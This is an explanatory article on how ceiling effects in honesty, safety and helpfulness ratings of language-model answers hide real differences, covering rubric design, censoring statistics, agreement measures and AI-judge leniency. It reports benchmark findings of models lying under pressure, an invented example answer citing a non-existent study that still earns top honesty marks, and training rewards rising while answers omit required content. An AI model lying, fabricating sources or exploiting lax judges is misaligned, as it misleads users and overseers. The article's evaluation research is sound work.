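# Ceiling effects in feedback rubrics and the honesty and safety differences they hide

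## What does it mean for a rating to reach its ceiling?

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch at the top of a scale, so that differences above that point do not show. For example, if half the class gets full marks on an easy exam, the exam can still separate those who pass from those who fail, but it cannot rank the best students.

Ratings of language models' answers, whether given by people or AI systems, can have the same problem. Developers use these ratings to train and compare models, often on separate qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. When nearly every answer gets the top mark for honesty, the honesty rating cannot rank the answers and provides no useful signal for training. This does no damage if all the answers are honest, but it matters a good deal if some of them mislead people despite their top marks, and the ratings look the same in both cases.

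### How people and AI judges rate answers

Much feedback comes from raters who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used this format at the AI company Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, and typically asked people to pick the most helpful and honest answer. Because one click covered both qualities, nobody can tell from it which one decided the choice. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic also invited crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers in a separate task.

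A rater can score a single answer, commonly from 1 to 5, instead of choosing the better of two. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both formats, along with a graded comparison in which the rater marks how much better one answer is than the other on a scale of, say, eight points. An even number of points rules out ties. Ceilings are mainly a problem for scores on single answers, because several answers can all get a 5. A forced choice always produces a winner, though the choice may be arbitrary.

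A feedback rubric is a written list of the things a rater scores in an answer and the rules for scoring them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes it as a set, R(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_K}, where each prompt x has its own K entries. An entry may be a dimension, a broad quality rated on a scale, such as honesty from 1 to 5. It may also be a criterion, a specific requirement usually marked pass or fail, such as "states the maximum daily dose". (Some papers confusingly call a single criterion a "rubric".) Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, also distinguish rubrics that produce one overall score from rubrics that score each entry separately. Separate scores at least make it possible to see when the scores on one dimension have stopped varying.

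People did the early rating work, but they are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of it to an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. In *UltraFeedback*, for example, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

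Developers often use such feedback to train a reward model, which predicts how a rater would rate or rank answers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard form, in which the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers then train the policy, the language model they want to improve, to give answers with a higher predicted reward.

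Group-relative training algorithms such as GRPO compare the scores of several answers to the same prompt. *RuACT* (2026), a paper on training with pass-or-fail criteria, gives the advantage of answer i as Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε), where R is the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers above the group's mean more likely and answers below it less likely. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) notes that a group with equal scores therefore gives no update, however high those scores are.

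### Honesty, truthfulness and harmlessness

The trio of helpful, honest and harmless comes from Askell and colleagues. In their account, a harmless answer is not offensive or discriminatory, does not assist in a dangerous act, and takes care with sensitive advice. Harmlessness is distinct from honesty, since accurate instructions for building a bomb are honest but harmful, while a white lie about a disappointing gift is dishonest but, most people would say, fairly harmless. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published guidance for its model Claude, covers avoiding harm under a separate heading from honesty and also rules out white lies.

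Honesty and factual correctness are harder to separate. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that avoids stating falsehoods. A system with mistaken beliefs can therefore be honest and wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly defines dishonesty as stating something the system assesses to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that it assesses to be true. It adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. A rater who sees only a single answer usually lacks that insight.

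Anthropic uses "truthful" for sincerely asserting only what one believes, which *Truthful AI* would call honest. Here, truthfulness means that what an answer states is correct, and honesty means that the answer does not mislead and that its confidence fits what the model knows. Honesty in this sense includes calibration. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Honesty also rules out deception by selective emphasis or by technically true statements, both of which Anthropic lists. A rater who only looks for false sentences will miss both kinds of deception.

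Rating scales in actual use blur the distinction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for collecting AI feedback that builds on *UltraFeedback*, includes the full instructions for its AI judge. On the honesty scale, an answer gets 5 if it is "correct and confident" or if it precisely marks its own possible mistakes. An answer of "I don't know" gets 3, and a confident but entirely wrong answer gets 1. So a model that rightly admits ignorance scores below one that guesses confidently and happens to be right. A model can therefore move towards the ceiling by knowing more, with no change in its honesty.

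### Five answers and a flat column

Suppose a user asks whether regular walking lowers blood pressure, and what the evidence is. A rater scores five answers from 1 to 5. (The example is invented.)

| Answer | Content | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and clear, cites a real review and states its limits | 5 | 5 |
| B | Correct, but only two sentences long | 3 | 5 |
| C | Correct and detailed, cites a study that does not exist | 5 | 5 |
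| D | Correct, but mostly about diet | 2 | 5 |
| E | Correct, admits that it cannot name a particular study | 4 | 5 |

The helpfulness scores separate the answers, apart from one tie. The honesty scores are all the same, although C contains a fabrication and E openly admits a gap. Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's scores across dimensions to get one reward, and by that rule A and C tie for first place with 5.0, ahead of E with 4.5. If a rater had looked for the study and given C a 1 for honesty, its average would have dropped to 3.0, putting it last, below even the answer about diet. In group-relative training, C would have gone from 0.6 above the group's mean to 1.0 below it, so the policy would have learned to avoid that answer instead of imitating it.

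The honesty dimension in this table is saturated. A dimension, criterion or test is saturated when all or nearly all the compared answers or models get the top score. *RuACT* is stricter and calls a pass-or-fail criterion saturated only when every answer in the sampled group passes it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a whole test saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the test's ceiling, which the researchers estimate from the highest score any model has reached. If the best models are indistinguishable but still some way below the ceiling, the researchers call this stagnation.

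Saturation overlaps with the ceiling effect, but a ceiling effect concerns how scores are distributed on a scale, while saturation concerns whether a measure still separates a particular set of answers or models. Saturation can therefore disappear when the set changes. For example, a criterion that every answer from a strong model passes may still separate a weak model's answers well.

Range restriction means that scores vary less in a sample than in the population of interest, which usually weakens correlations. It can occur without a ceiling. A researcher who rates answers from only one mediocre model might see only 3s and 4s for helpfulness on a scale that goes much higher, because the sample covers such a narrow range of answers. A scale that is too short produces a ceiling even when the researcher samples every kind of answer. The two problems often occur together because people mostly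 want to compare strong models with each other.

### Four causes of a pile of top marks

Ratings sometimes reach their ceiling because all the answers are good. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is not always bad, because on a valid test it means that models have solved the task. A criterion such as "does not insult the user" may well be saturated for this reason for most current models on most prompts, and it can still serve as a threshold. But this interpretation requires a valid test, and the scores cannot establish validity.

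A scale may also end too early, so that its top mark covers both better and worse answers. The instructions in *ActiveUltraFeedback* show how this can happen. An accurate answer with useful information gets 3 on the helpfulness scale, which leaves two levels for answers that offer more, but if it is free of hallucinations (invented or false content), it already gets 5 on the truthfulness scale. As models improve, their answers seem bound to cluster at the top of scales that define the top mark as the absence of a fault, and people tend to define honesty and harmlessness this way.

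*RuACT* provides some direct evidence that top marks can hide real differences. Researchers took medical criteria that all eight sampled answers had passed and had a separate AI judge score the same answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The scores differed within the group for 71% of these criteria. Any nonzero difference counted, so random variation in the judge could account for part of this figure, and no medical expert checked the scores. Because the criteria were medical, applying the result to honesty is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

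A rating can also reach its ceiling because the rater misses a fault. *MetaRubric* (2026), another study of training with criteria, reports that an AI judge can give "vacuous credit", a high score on a criterion when the answer contains none of the required information. During training, the reward rose while scores from a stricter panel of judges fell. These faults were omissions of required content. An invented source is a different kind of fault and arguably harder to catch, because the judge has to know or look up which sources exist. AI judges also tend to mark generously. Rao and Callison-Burch measured a positive bias in Google's Gemini-3-Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, using criteria such as factual accuracy and naturalness but none for honesty.

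Even with a good scale and a careful rater, models will all get top marks if the prompts give them no occasion to fail. If a model answers a hundred geography questions without lying, we learn little about its honesty, because it had no reason to lie. The best evidence here comes from *The MASK Benchmark*, in which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on about 1,500 cases. In each case, they asked the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent reply as its belief. They also gave it a prompt with an incentive to state the opposite, for instance in a press statement. They counted it as a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicted its neutral reply.

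Most of the leading models scored high on existing truthfulness tests. Under pressure, however, none of the models in the published comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten models in the paper's table of lying rates, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Ren and colleagues also found that models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest. The ten models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may have quite different rates. Even so, high scores on questions without pressure were a poor guide to how the same models would behave under pressure.

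Only the first of these explanations, that the answers are all good, is good news, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which one applies. In the table, C received a 5 for honesty because the rater missed a fault, but the same column of five 5s could have come about in other ways. If C had cited a real study, the scores would be fair. If the rules had required only a correct conclusion for the top mark, C would have earned its 5 and the problem would be the scale. If the user had never asked for evidence, C might have had no reason to invent a study, and the rater would have had no fault to miss. More scores would not help, since ten thousand 5s fit all four explanations as well as five do. Someone who wants to know which explanation is true has to read the answers, check the sources, or ask the model a harder question.

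## What does a ceiling do to the statistics researchers rely on?

Researchers average ratings, correlate them with other measures and check whether two raters agree. A large share of top marks distorts each of these calculations differently. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have studied the problem for decades, so most of the real data come from memory tests and health questionnaires. The same arithmetic applies to honesty and safety ratings wherever its assumptions hold, but these data don't show how large the distortion is in those ratings. The examples about AI models in this section use made-up numbers.

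### Averages near the cap

Suppose that answers have true honesty scores that can go above 5, but the scale stops at 5. The rater then records min(true score, 5), so a 4.2 stays a 4.2 and a 6.3 becomes a 5. Statisticians call this censoring. (Raters also round to whole marks, which complicates the sums without changing the point.)

If two models' true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 5.5 and 6.5, a cap of 5 lowers their observed means to about 4.80 and 4.97. The gap between them shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.17. In general, the observed mean is μ − (μ − c)Φ(z) − σφ(z), where μ is the true mean, σ the standard deviation, c the cap and z = (μ − c)/σ. Φ(z) is the share of answers that reach the cap, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The total subtracted from μ is the average amount by which true scores exceed the cap, counting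 zero for answers below it.

| True mean | Share of answers at the cap | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2% | 2.99 |
| 4.0 | 16% | 3.92 |
| 5.0 | 50% | 4.60 |
| 5.5 | 69% | 4.80 |
| 6.5 | 93% | 4.97 |

Lower down the scale, a gap of 1.0 between true means of 3 and 4 survives almost intact, at 0.93.

The standard deviations also shrink, to 0.41 and 0.15 for the two models at the top. A significance test compares the gap with the spread, so the smaller spread partly offsets the smaller gap. Measured in standard deviations, the gap falls only from 1.0 to about 0.54, and a researcher would need between three and four times as many answers to detect it. A large study would still distinguish the models, but someone comparing 4.80 with 4.97 by eye would probably judge them equal.

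A cap can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has a true mean of 4.8 and a spread of 0.5, while model B has a true mean of 5.0 and a spread of 1.5. The observed means are 4.68 for A and 4.40 for B, because the cap lowers B's highest scores but leaves its low ones unchanged. Researchers might want this effect when measuring honesty, since an exceptionally candid answer hardly makes up for a lie, but they should choose it deliberately rather than let it follow from where the scale happens to end.

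Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor data*, simulated how often unequal spreads produce a false finding. They generated pairs of before-and-after scores with equal true means and spreads of 1 and 1.5, and set the cap so that 10% of the "before" scores reached it. An ordinary t-test should produce a false finding in about 5% of such runs. It did so in 18% of runs with 100 people and in 63% of runs with 500. The rate rose with sample size because the false gap between the means stayed the same size while its standard error shrank. When the spreads were also equal, the rate stayed near 5% even with 30% of scores at the cap.

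### Can a statistical model recover the lost scores?

The classical treatment of a ceiling comes from a problem with a floor. Amemiya recounts in *Tobit Models* that the economist James Tobin was analysing household spending on durable goods, which cannot be less than zero. Tobin published his method in 1958 in "Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables" (*Econometrica*, volume 26, issue 1), and economists now call it Tobit regression.

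Tobit regression keeps the scores at the cap but treats them as lower bounds. For any proposed mean μ and standard deviation σ, a score of 4.2 contributes the probability density at 4.2, while a score at the cap of 5 contributes the probability of scoring 5 or more, which is 1 − Φ((5 − μ)/σ). The researcher then picks the μ and σ that make the whole set of scores most likely.

Wang and Li applied the Tobit model to data from 96 young adults who tried to recall a list of 12 words on two occasions. A third of them recalled all 12 words on one occasion, and 42% did on the other. The ordinary comparison found an improvement of 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). The Tobit estimate was 0.38 words, which was significant (p = 0.045). This is a modest success, because the interval from a Bayesian version of the model ran from 0.01 to 0.76, and a "true score" above 12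 on a 12-word list makes sense only if we imagine a longer list.

The correction can be larger. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 29% of mood ratings after class were at the top of a seven-point scale. The estimated effect of children's mood before class on their mood afterwards rose from 0.28 in an ordinary multilevel model to 0.63 in a Tobit model. But the two models seem to have handled repeated ratings from the same child differently, so the ceiling may not explain the whole difference.

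Tobit has serious limits for AI feedback. If every answer gets a 5, it gives no estimate, because raising the assumed mean always makes the data more likely. If 93% of answers get a 5, the estimate depends almost entirely on the remaining 7% and on the assumption that the true scores are normally distributed. Tobit also treats every 5 as "5 or better". When an answer got its 5 because the rater missed an invented source, its true score is well below 5, and the model raises the estimate when it should lower it.

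A ceiling makes a finding of "no difference" weaker evidence, but it is not evidence that a hidden difference exists. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) recounts a dispute over a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Simone Schnall, in which people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference, and Schnall objected that too many participants had given the maximum rating. Other researchers reanalysed the data with a Tobit model and still found no significant effect, and one simulation put the replication's chance of detecting the original effect at 70% to 84% despite the ceiling.

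In simulations, Šimkovic and Träuble found that ceilings biased equivalence tests, which researchers use to show that a difference is negligible. This is another reason to be careful with claims that two groups are the same. Two models with honesty averages of 4.9 might well pass an equivalence test because of the scale alone.

### Correlations: selected scores and capped scores

Researchers might use a correlation to check whether an AI judge's honesty scores track those of human experts. Range restriction weakens such a correlation, and when its cause is selection there is a formula for how much:

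r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

R is the correlation in the full population, r is the correlation in the restricted sample, and u is the sample's standard deviation divided by the population's. Suppose the judge and the experts correlate at 0.6 across answers from many models (R = 0.6), and a researcher then looks only at a few good models, whose scores have half the spread (u = 0.5). The correlation drops to about 0.35 (r = 0.35), although the judge is no worse than before.

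Solving the formula for R gives a correction, R = r / √(u² + r² − r²u²). Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, trace it to Robert Thorndike's 1949 work and call it by far the most widely used correction of its kind. It assumes that the two variables have a straight-line relationship, that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, and that someone selected the sample directly on one of the variables. Le and Schmidt say such direct selection is rare. Selection is usually on a third variable, in which case the formula tends to undercorrect. This is probably true of comparisons of AI models, since researchers choose models for their general ability rather than their honesty scores.

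The correction also requires a reference population. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* makes this criticism of employment research, where the right population is everyone who might apply for the job and few studies have measured it. It is no clearer what the full population of model answers would be. Even specialists get these corrections wrong. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes previously unnoticed flaws in how earlier reviews of hiring tests applied them, and the revised estimates are often quite different.

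Censoring is a worse problem for the formula because it breaks the assumptions about the line and the scatter. Suppose two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.60 across a large set of answers. If a researcher discards the half with the higher honesty scores, the correlation in the remaining half is 0.41, and the formula restores it to 0.60. If the researcher keeps every answer but the scale caps the upper half at a single mark, the correlation is 0.51, and the formula overcorrects it to 0.72. With 90% of the answers at the cap, the correlation falls to 0.31 and the formula returns 0.86.

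Selection removes some answers but leaves the relationship among the rest unchanged. A cap keeps every answer but gives very different ones the same mark, which makes the fitted line too steep and concentrates the scatter at one end. The formula treats the reduced spread the same way in both cases.

For a dimension with many top marks, it seems safer to report the uncorrected correlation along with the share of answers at the cap. In the example with half the answers at the cap, the uncorrected 0.51 is closer to the truth than the corrected 0.72. There is still a reasonable case for correcting, because according to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, the psychometric literature has found corrected correlations less biased than uncorrected ones even when the assumptions fail in various ways.

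### High agreement, no kappa

Now suppose two raters label 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Both call 90 of the answers safe, and each calls a different five of the other 10 unsafe. The raters agree on 90% of the answers, but Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement between two raters, is about −0.05.

Kappa is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the raters had labelled independently, each with the same share of "safe" labels. Both raters used "safe" 95% of the time, so Pₑ = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The observed agreement of 0.90 is slightly lower, so kappa is negative. If both raters had called everything safe, Pₒ and Pₑ would both be 1, and kappa would be zero divided by zero.

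This combination of high agreement and low kappa is a paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, worked through exactly this table with several proposed replacements:

| Measure | How it works | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Compares agreement with that of independent raters | −0.05 |
| PABAK | Twice the raw agreement, minus 1 | 0.80 |
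| Gwet's AC1 | Like kappa, but with a different estimate of chance agreement | 0.89 |
| Bangdiwala's B | Squared counts of agreement, divided by the most the raters' totals allow | 0.895 |

They recommend B, which one of them invented.

*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the fair objection that kappa's correction for chance treats the raters as if they always guessed. If two experts call 95% of answers safe because 95% plainly are safe, kappa attributes most of their agreement to chance.

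The replacements have a worse problem, at least for safety, because they can be high even when raters disagree as often as is arithmetically possible. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, give the example of two raters who disagree this often while each rating 90% of cases positive. Their AC1 is still 0.76. The raters in the safety example also disagree as often as possible, since 90% is the lowest agreement two raters can have when each calls five answers out of 100 unsafe. If they had picked their five at random, AC1 would have averaged about 0.895 and B about 0.90, both slightly higher than for the actual raters. An AC1 of 0.89 therefore does not show that either rater can recognise an unsafe answer.

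The choice of measure can also change the wording of a conclusion. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.885 on the same 1,170 decisions. On a popular scale of verbal labels, the kappa counts as "substantial" agreement and the AC1 as "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object to applying these labels to AC1 because they were meant for kappa.

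de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, offer what looks like the best way out. They point out that kappa is a relative measure, which compares the raters' errors with the variety in the sample. A weighing scale that is off by half a kilogram is fine for adults and poor for newborn babies, who all weigh nearly the same. Answers that are nearly all safe are like the newborns. The researchers recommend reporting agreement separately for each label. If a is the number of answers that both raters call safe, d the number that both call unsafe, and b and c the two kinds of split, agreement on "safe" is 2a / (2a + b + c) and agreement on "unsafe" is 2d / (2d + b + c).

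In the example, agreement on "safe" is 95% and agreement on "unsafe" is 0%. The second figure shows whether these raters can find unsafe answers, but both it and kappa are unstable because they depend on so few answers. If the raters still called five answers unsafe each but happened to agree on two of them, agreement on "unsafe" would rise to 40% and kappa to 0.37.

### What an easy criterion can measure

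For pass-or-fail criteria, researchers can calculate exactly how much information a ceiling removes by using item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. In the two-parameter model, the probability of passing is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is how much of the measured quality the model under test has, b is the difficulty of the criterion, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the pass rate rises around θ = b.

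The information that one criterion provides about θ is a²P(1 − P). At a pass rate of 50% this is 0.25a², and at 99% it is about 0.01a², so around 25 criteria with a 99% pass rate provide as much information as one with a 50% pass rate and the same discrimination. The standard error of the estimate of θ is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, a hundred criteria at 50% give a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred at 99% give a standard error of 1.0, which is too imprecise to separate most pairs of similar models.

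With a = 1, a criterion that a strong model passes 99% of the time is most informative about a model whose θ is 4.6 points lower, because that model passes it half the time. Making the criterion sharper by doubling a quadruples the information at a given pass rate, but at 99% this yields only 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a criterion with a = 1 at 50%.

These figures depend on the assumptions that a single quality determines all the passes and failures and that the judge marks them correctly. Honesty may not be a single quality, since a model that never invents sources might still flatter its users. Information measures only how well a criterion helps to place a model on a scale. A criterion such as "does not explain how to make a nerve agent" provides almost no information about θ when models pass it 99% of the time, but the 1% of failures could matter more than everything else in the rubric.

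### When nobody finds a failure

For rare and serious failures, how often they happen matters far more than the average. If a researcher checks n answers and finds no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. If failures occur at a rate p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

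Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects. When planning the study reported in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers calculated that if none of 1,250 patients given the painkiller had a liver problem, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. The same calculation applies to chatbots. If none of 1,000 test answers contains a fabricated source, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000, and a service that gives a million similar answers a day could produce up to 3,000 fabrications daily. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need 30,000 answers without a failure.

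The actual rate may be far below the limit, or zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. A limit can also be calculated for a subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 50 of the thousand test questions were medical, the limit for medical questions would be 6%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for a drug's serious side effects when none are reported. This matters even more with AI judges. If a judge catches only half of all fabrications, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if it catches one in ten, the limit is 30/n. A judge that never notices fabrications would report zero failures however many answers it read, so the rule would set no limit. The rule also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users ask, which is unlikely when users are trying to provoke a harmful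 answer.

### How many top marks make a ceiling?

Health researchers often declare a ceiling effect when more than 15% of people get the best possible score. *Comparing the EQ-5D-5L and stroke impact scale 2.0 in stroke patients* cites a 2007 paper by Terwee and colleagues for this threshold. The threshold can at least flag large differences between instruments. In *Feasibility of 4 patient-reported outcome measures in a registry setting*, which covered about 6,000 Danish hip patients, 46% had the top score on the EQ-5D Index, a short measure of general health, while fewer than 15% did on the SF-12, another general health questionnaire.

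But the 15% cutoff is a convention, and other researchers use different ones. *Assessment of the Psychometric Properties of the Tampa Scale of Kinesiophobia (TSK)*, a Polish study of a questionnaire about fear of movement, used 20%, and *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis 24 Items Questionnaire* accepted anything below 30%. A strict cutoff also produces odd results. In *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Young Disability Questionnaire-Spine into Turkish for children with spinal pain*, 14.6% of answers to a question about sleep were at the maximum, so by the 15% cutoff the question had no ceiling effect.

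Two sets of scores can both pass the 15% rule and still show a false difference if one set is more variable than the other. Wang and Li's simulations found serious bias when only 10% of the "before" scores were at the cap, but they are not quite a fair test of the rule because about 20% of the "after" scores were also at the cap. If the cap is raised until only 15% of the more variable scores and 6% of the others reach it, two sets with equal true means still differ by about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with about 0.12 in the simulation. When the spreads are equal, far more than 15% of scores can be at the cap without creating a false difference.

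The acceptable share of top marks therefore depends on how the scores will be used. A share of 95% may be fine for checking a minimum standard, while 30% may be too high for ranking the best three models. The 15% rule suits AI feedback especially poorly because the scales are so short. If raters used all five marks equally often, 20% of answers would get a 5, which would count as a ceiling under the rule. The rule makes no sense for a pass-or-fail criterion, because any criterion that more than 15% of answers pass would count as having a ceiling.

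## Why do raters give top marks to flawed answers, and how can this be detected?

Some raters are generous with everyone. Others like one thing about an answer and give the rest of it higher scores as a result, or miss a fault because they would have to look something up to find it. AI judges also tend to use only a few points of the scale. Each of these can produce uniform 5s, but different checks detect them.

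### Leniency and halo

Psychologists found leniency and halo effects in ratings of employees and soldiers long before chatbots existed. Leniency means giving higher scores than the work deserves. In the halo effect, a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after noticing that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be.

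Leniency creates a ceiling when answers are already near the top of the scale. If a rater adds one mark to every answer on a five-point scale, answers worth 1, 2 and 3 get 2, 3 and 4 and keep their ranking. But answers worth 3, 4 and 5 get 4, 5 and 5, so the best two are tied. The same leniency therefore hides more differences as models improve.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) formalises this by extending the two-parameter model of item response theory from pass-or-fail criteria to longer scales. It replaces the single difficulty b with a threshold βₖ for each mark k, the quality above which the judge tends to give k or higher. A lenient judge has low thresholds. If quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold for a 5 is −1, about 84% of answers get a 5 (ignoring noise). If two neighbouring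 thresholds nearly coincide, the judge rarely uses the mark between them.

The model sets average quality to zero by assumption, so it can't be used to distinguish a lenient judge from a batch of excellent answers without outside information about how good the answers are.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared scores from 12 AI judges with human marks on 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge scored an average of 219 points higher than the most severe. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, so checking only correlations would have missed the largest difference between the judges. Switching to a newer version of a judge moved scores by up to 133 points, and averaging repeated scores from one judge made them more stable but no more accurate. Correcting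 a judge's scores using human marks on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that this kind of correction can remove.

Halo is harder to measure because good essays tend to be good in several ways at once. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for essay quality, then estimated halo from the remaining correlations between a judge's sub-scores. Requesting each sub-score separately halved these correlations. The study found no good evidence that the AI judges showed more halo than trained human markers.

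Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested for halo more directly by changing one quality and checking whether ratings of the others changed. They asked crowdworkers to mark model outputs for ten kinds of error. Some of the outputs were answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no more likely to contain false statements or contradict themselves, yet the workers reported more of both errors in them. This is halo in reverse, because one bad impression lowered other scores. A good impression could plausibly raise them in the same way.

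Information outside the answer can also influence AI judges' scores. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) showed judges the same texts with different invented feedback from earlier readers. Jev, a model built to return scores and choices instead of text, rated the texts' helpfulness 16.5 points out of 100 higher when the feedback was favourable than when it was unfavourable.

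### Faults that take work to find

Even a strict, fair rater can miss an invented source, because people paid to rate hundreds of answers have little reason to look up each source.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of this in overall scores. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 outputs, and another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had written lowered it far less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of outputs contained any, which is too few to conclude that the raters would have tolerated harmful answers.

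In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, perhaps because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that they are not a neutral reference, and the models date from 2023. Still, the finding is worrying for honesty ratings in particular, because unwarranted confidence is itself a failure of honesty and here also seems to have made raters less likely to notice other faults.

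A more recent but weaker example comes from physics teaching. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that entrants to the German Physics Olympiad used for practice. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether its feedback appeared factually correct, and gave it 4.4 on average. Two people checked all 64 cases and found errors in 13. Only two students mentioned an error in their comments, but comments were optional, so others may have noticed and said nothing.

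For the most popular problem, 27 students who had received correct feedback rated that feedback 4.3 on average, and nine who had received incorrect feedback rated theirs 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but nine ratings are too few for that to tell us much. Based on the published standard deviations, a rough 95% interval for the true gap runs from −0.5 to 1.1 points. The students may have been unable to tell good feedback from bad, or they may have marked the bad feedback down by a whole point. The study does show that able students can give incorrect feedback high marks for correctness, but it did not include questions about honesty.

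### AI judges and the unused half of the scale

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared about 4,000 ratings from people with GPT-3.5's ratings of the same answers. Each rating was a single score from 1 to 7 covering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. People and GPT-3.5 both gave about 80% of the answers more than a 4. But people often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time and mostly gave 5s and 6s. By the usual measure of a ceiling effect, the share of top marks, GPT-3.5 had almost none, although its scores were still bunched at 5 and 6.

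Bansal's team also asked raters to compare pairs of answers directly. For both people and GPT-3.5, these comparisons disagreed with the ratings nearly 60% of the time. The disagreements include pairs that had equal ratings but a clear winner in the direct comparison, so raters can see a difference between answers they rate equally.

Later judges show the same pattern. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 AI judges scored two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair. Some judges gave the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. The table shows how often three of the judges scored the preferred answer higher than, the same as, or lower than the rejected one.

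| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tied | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
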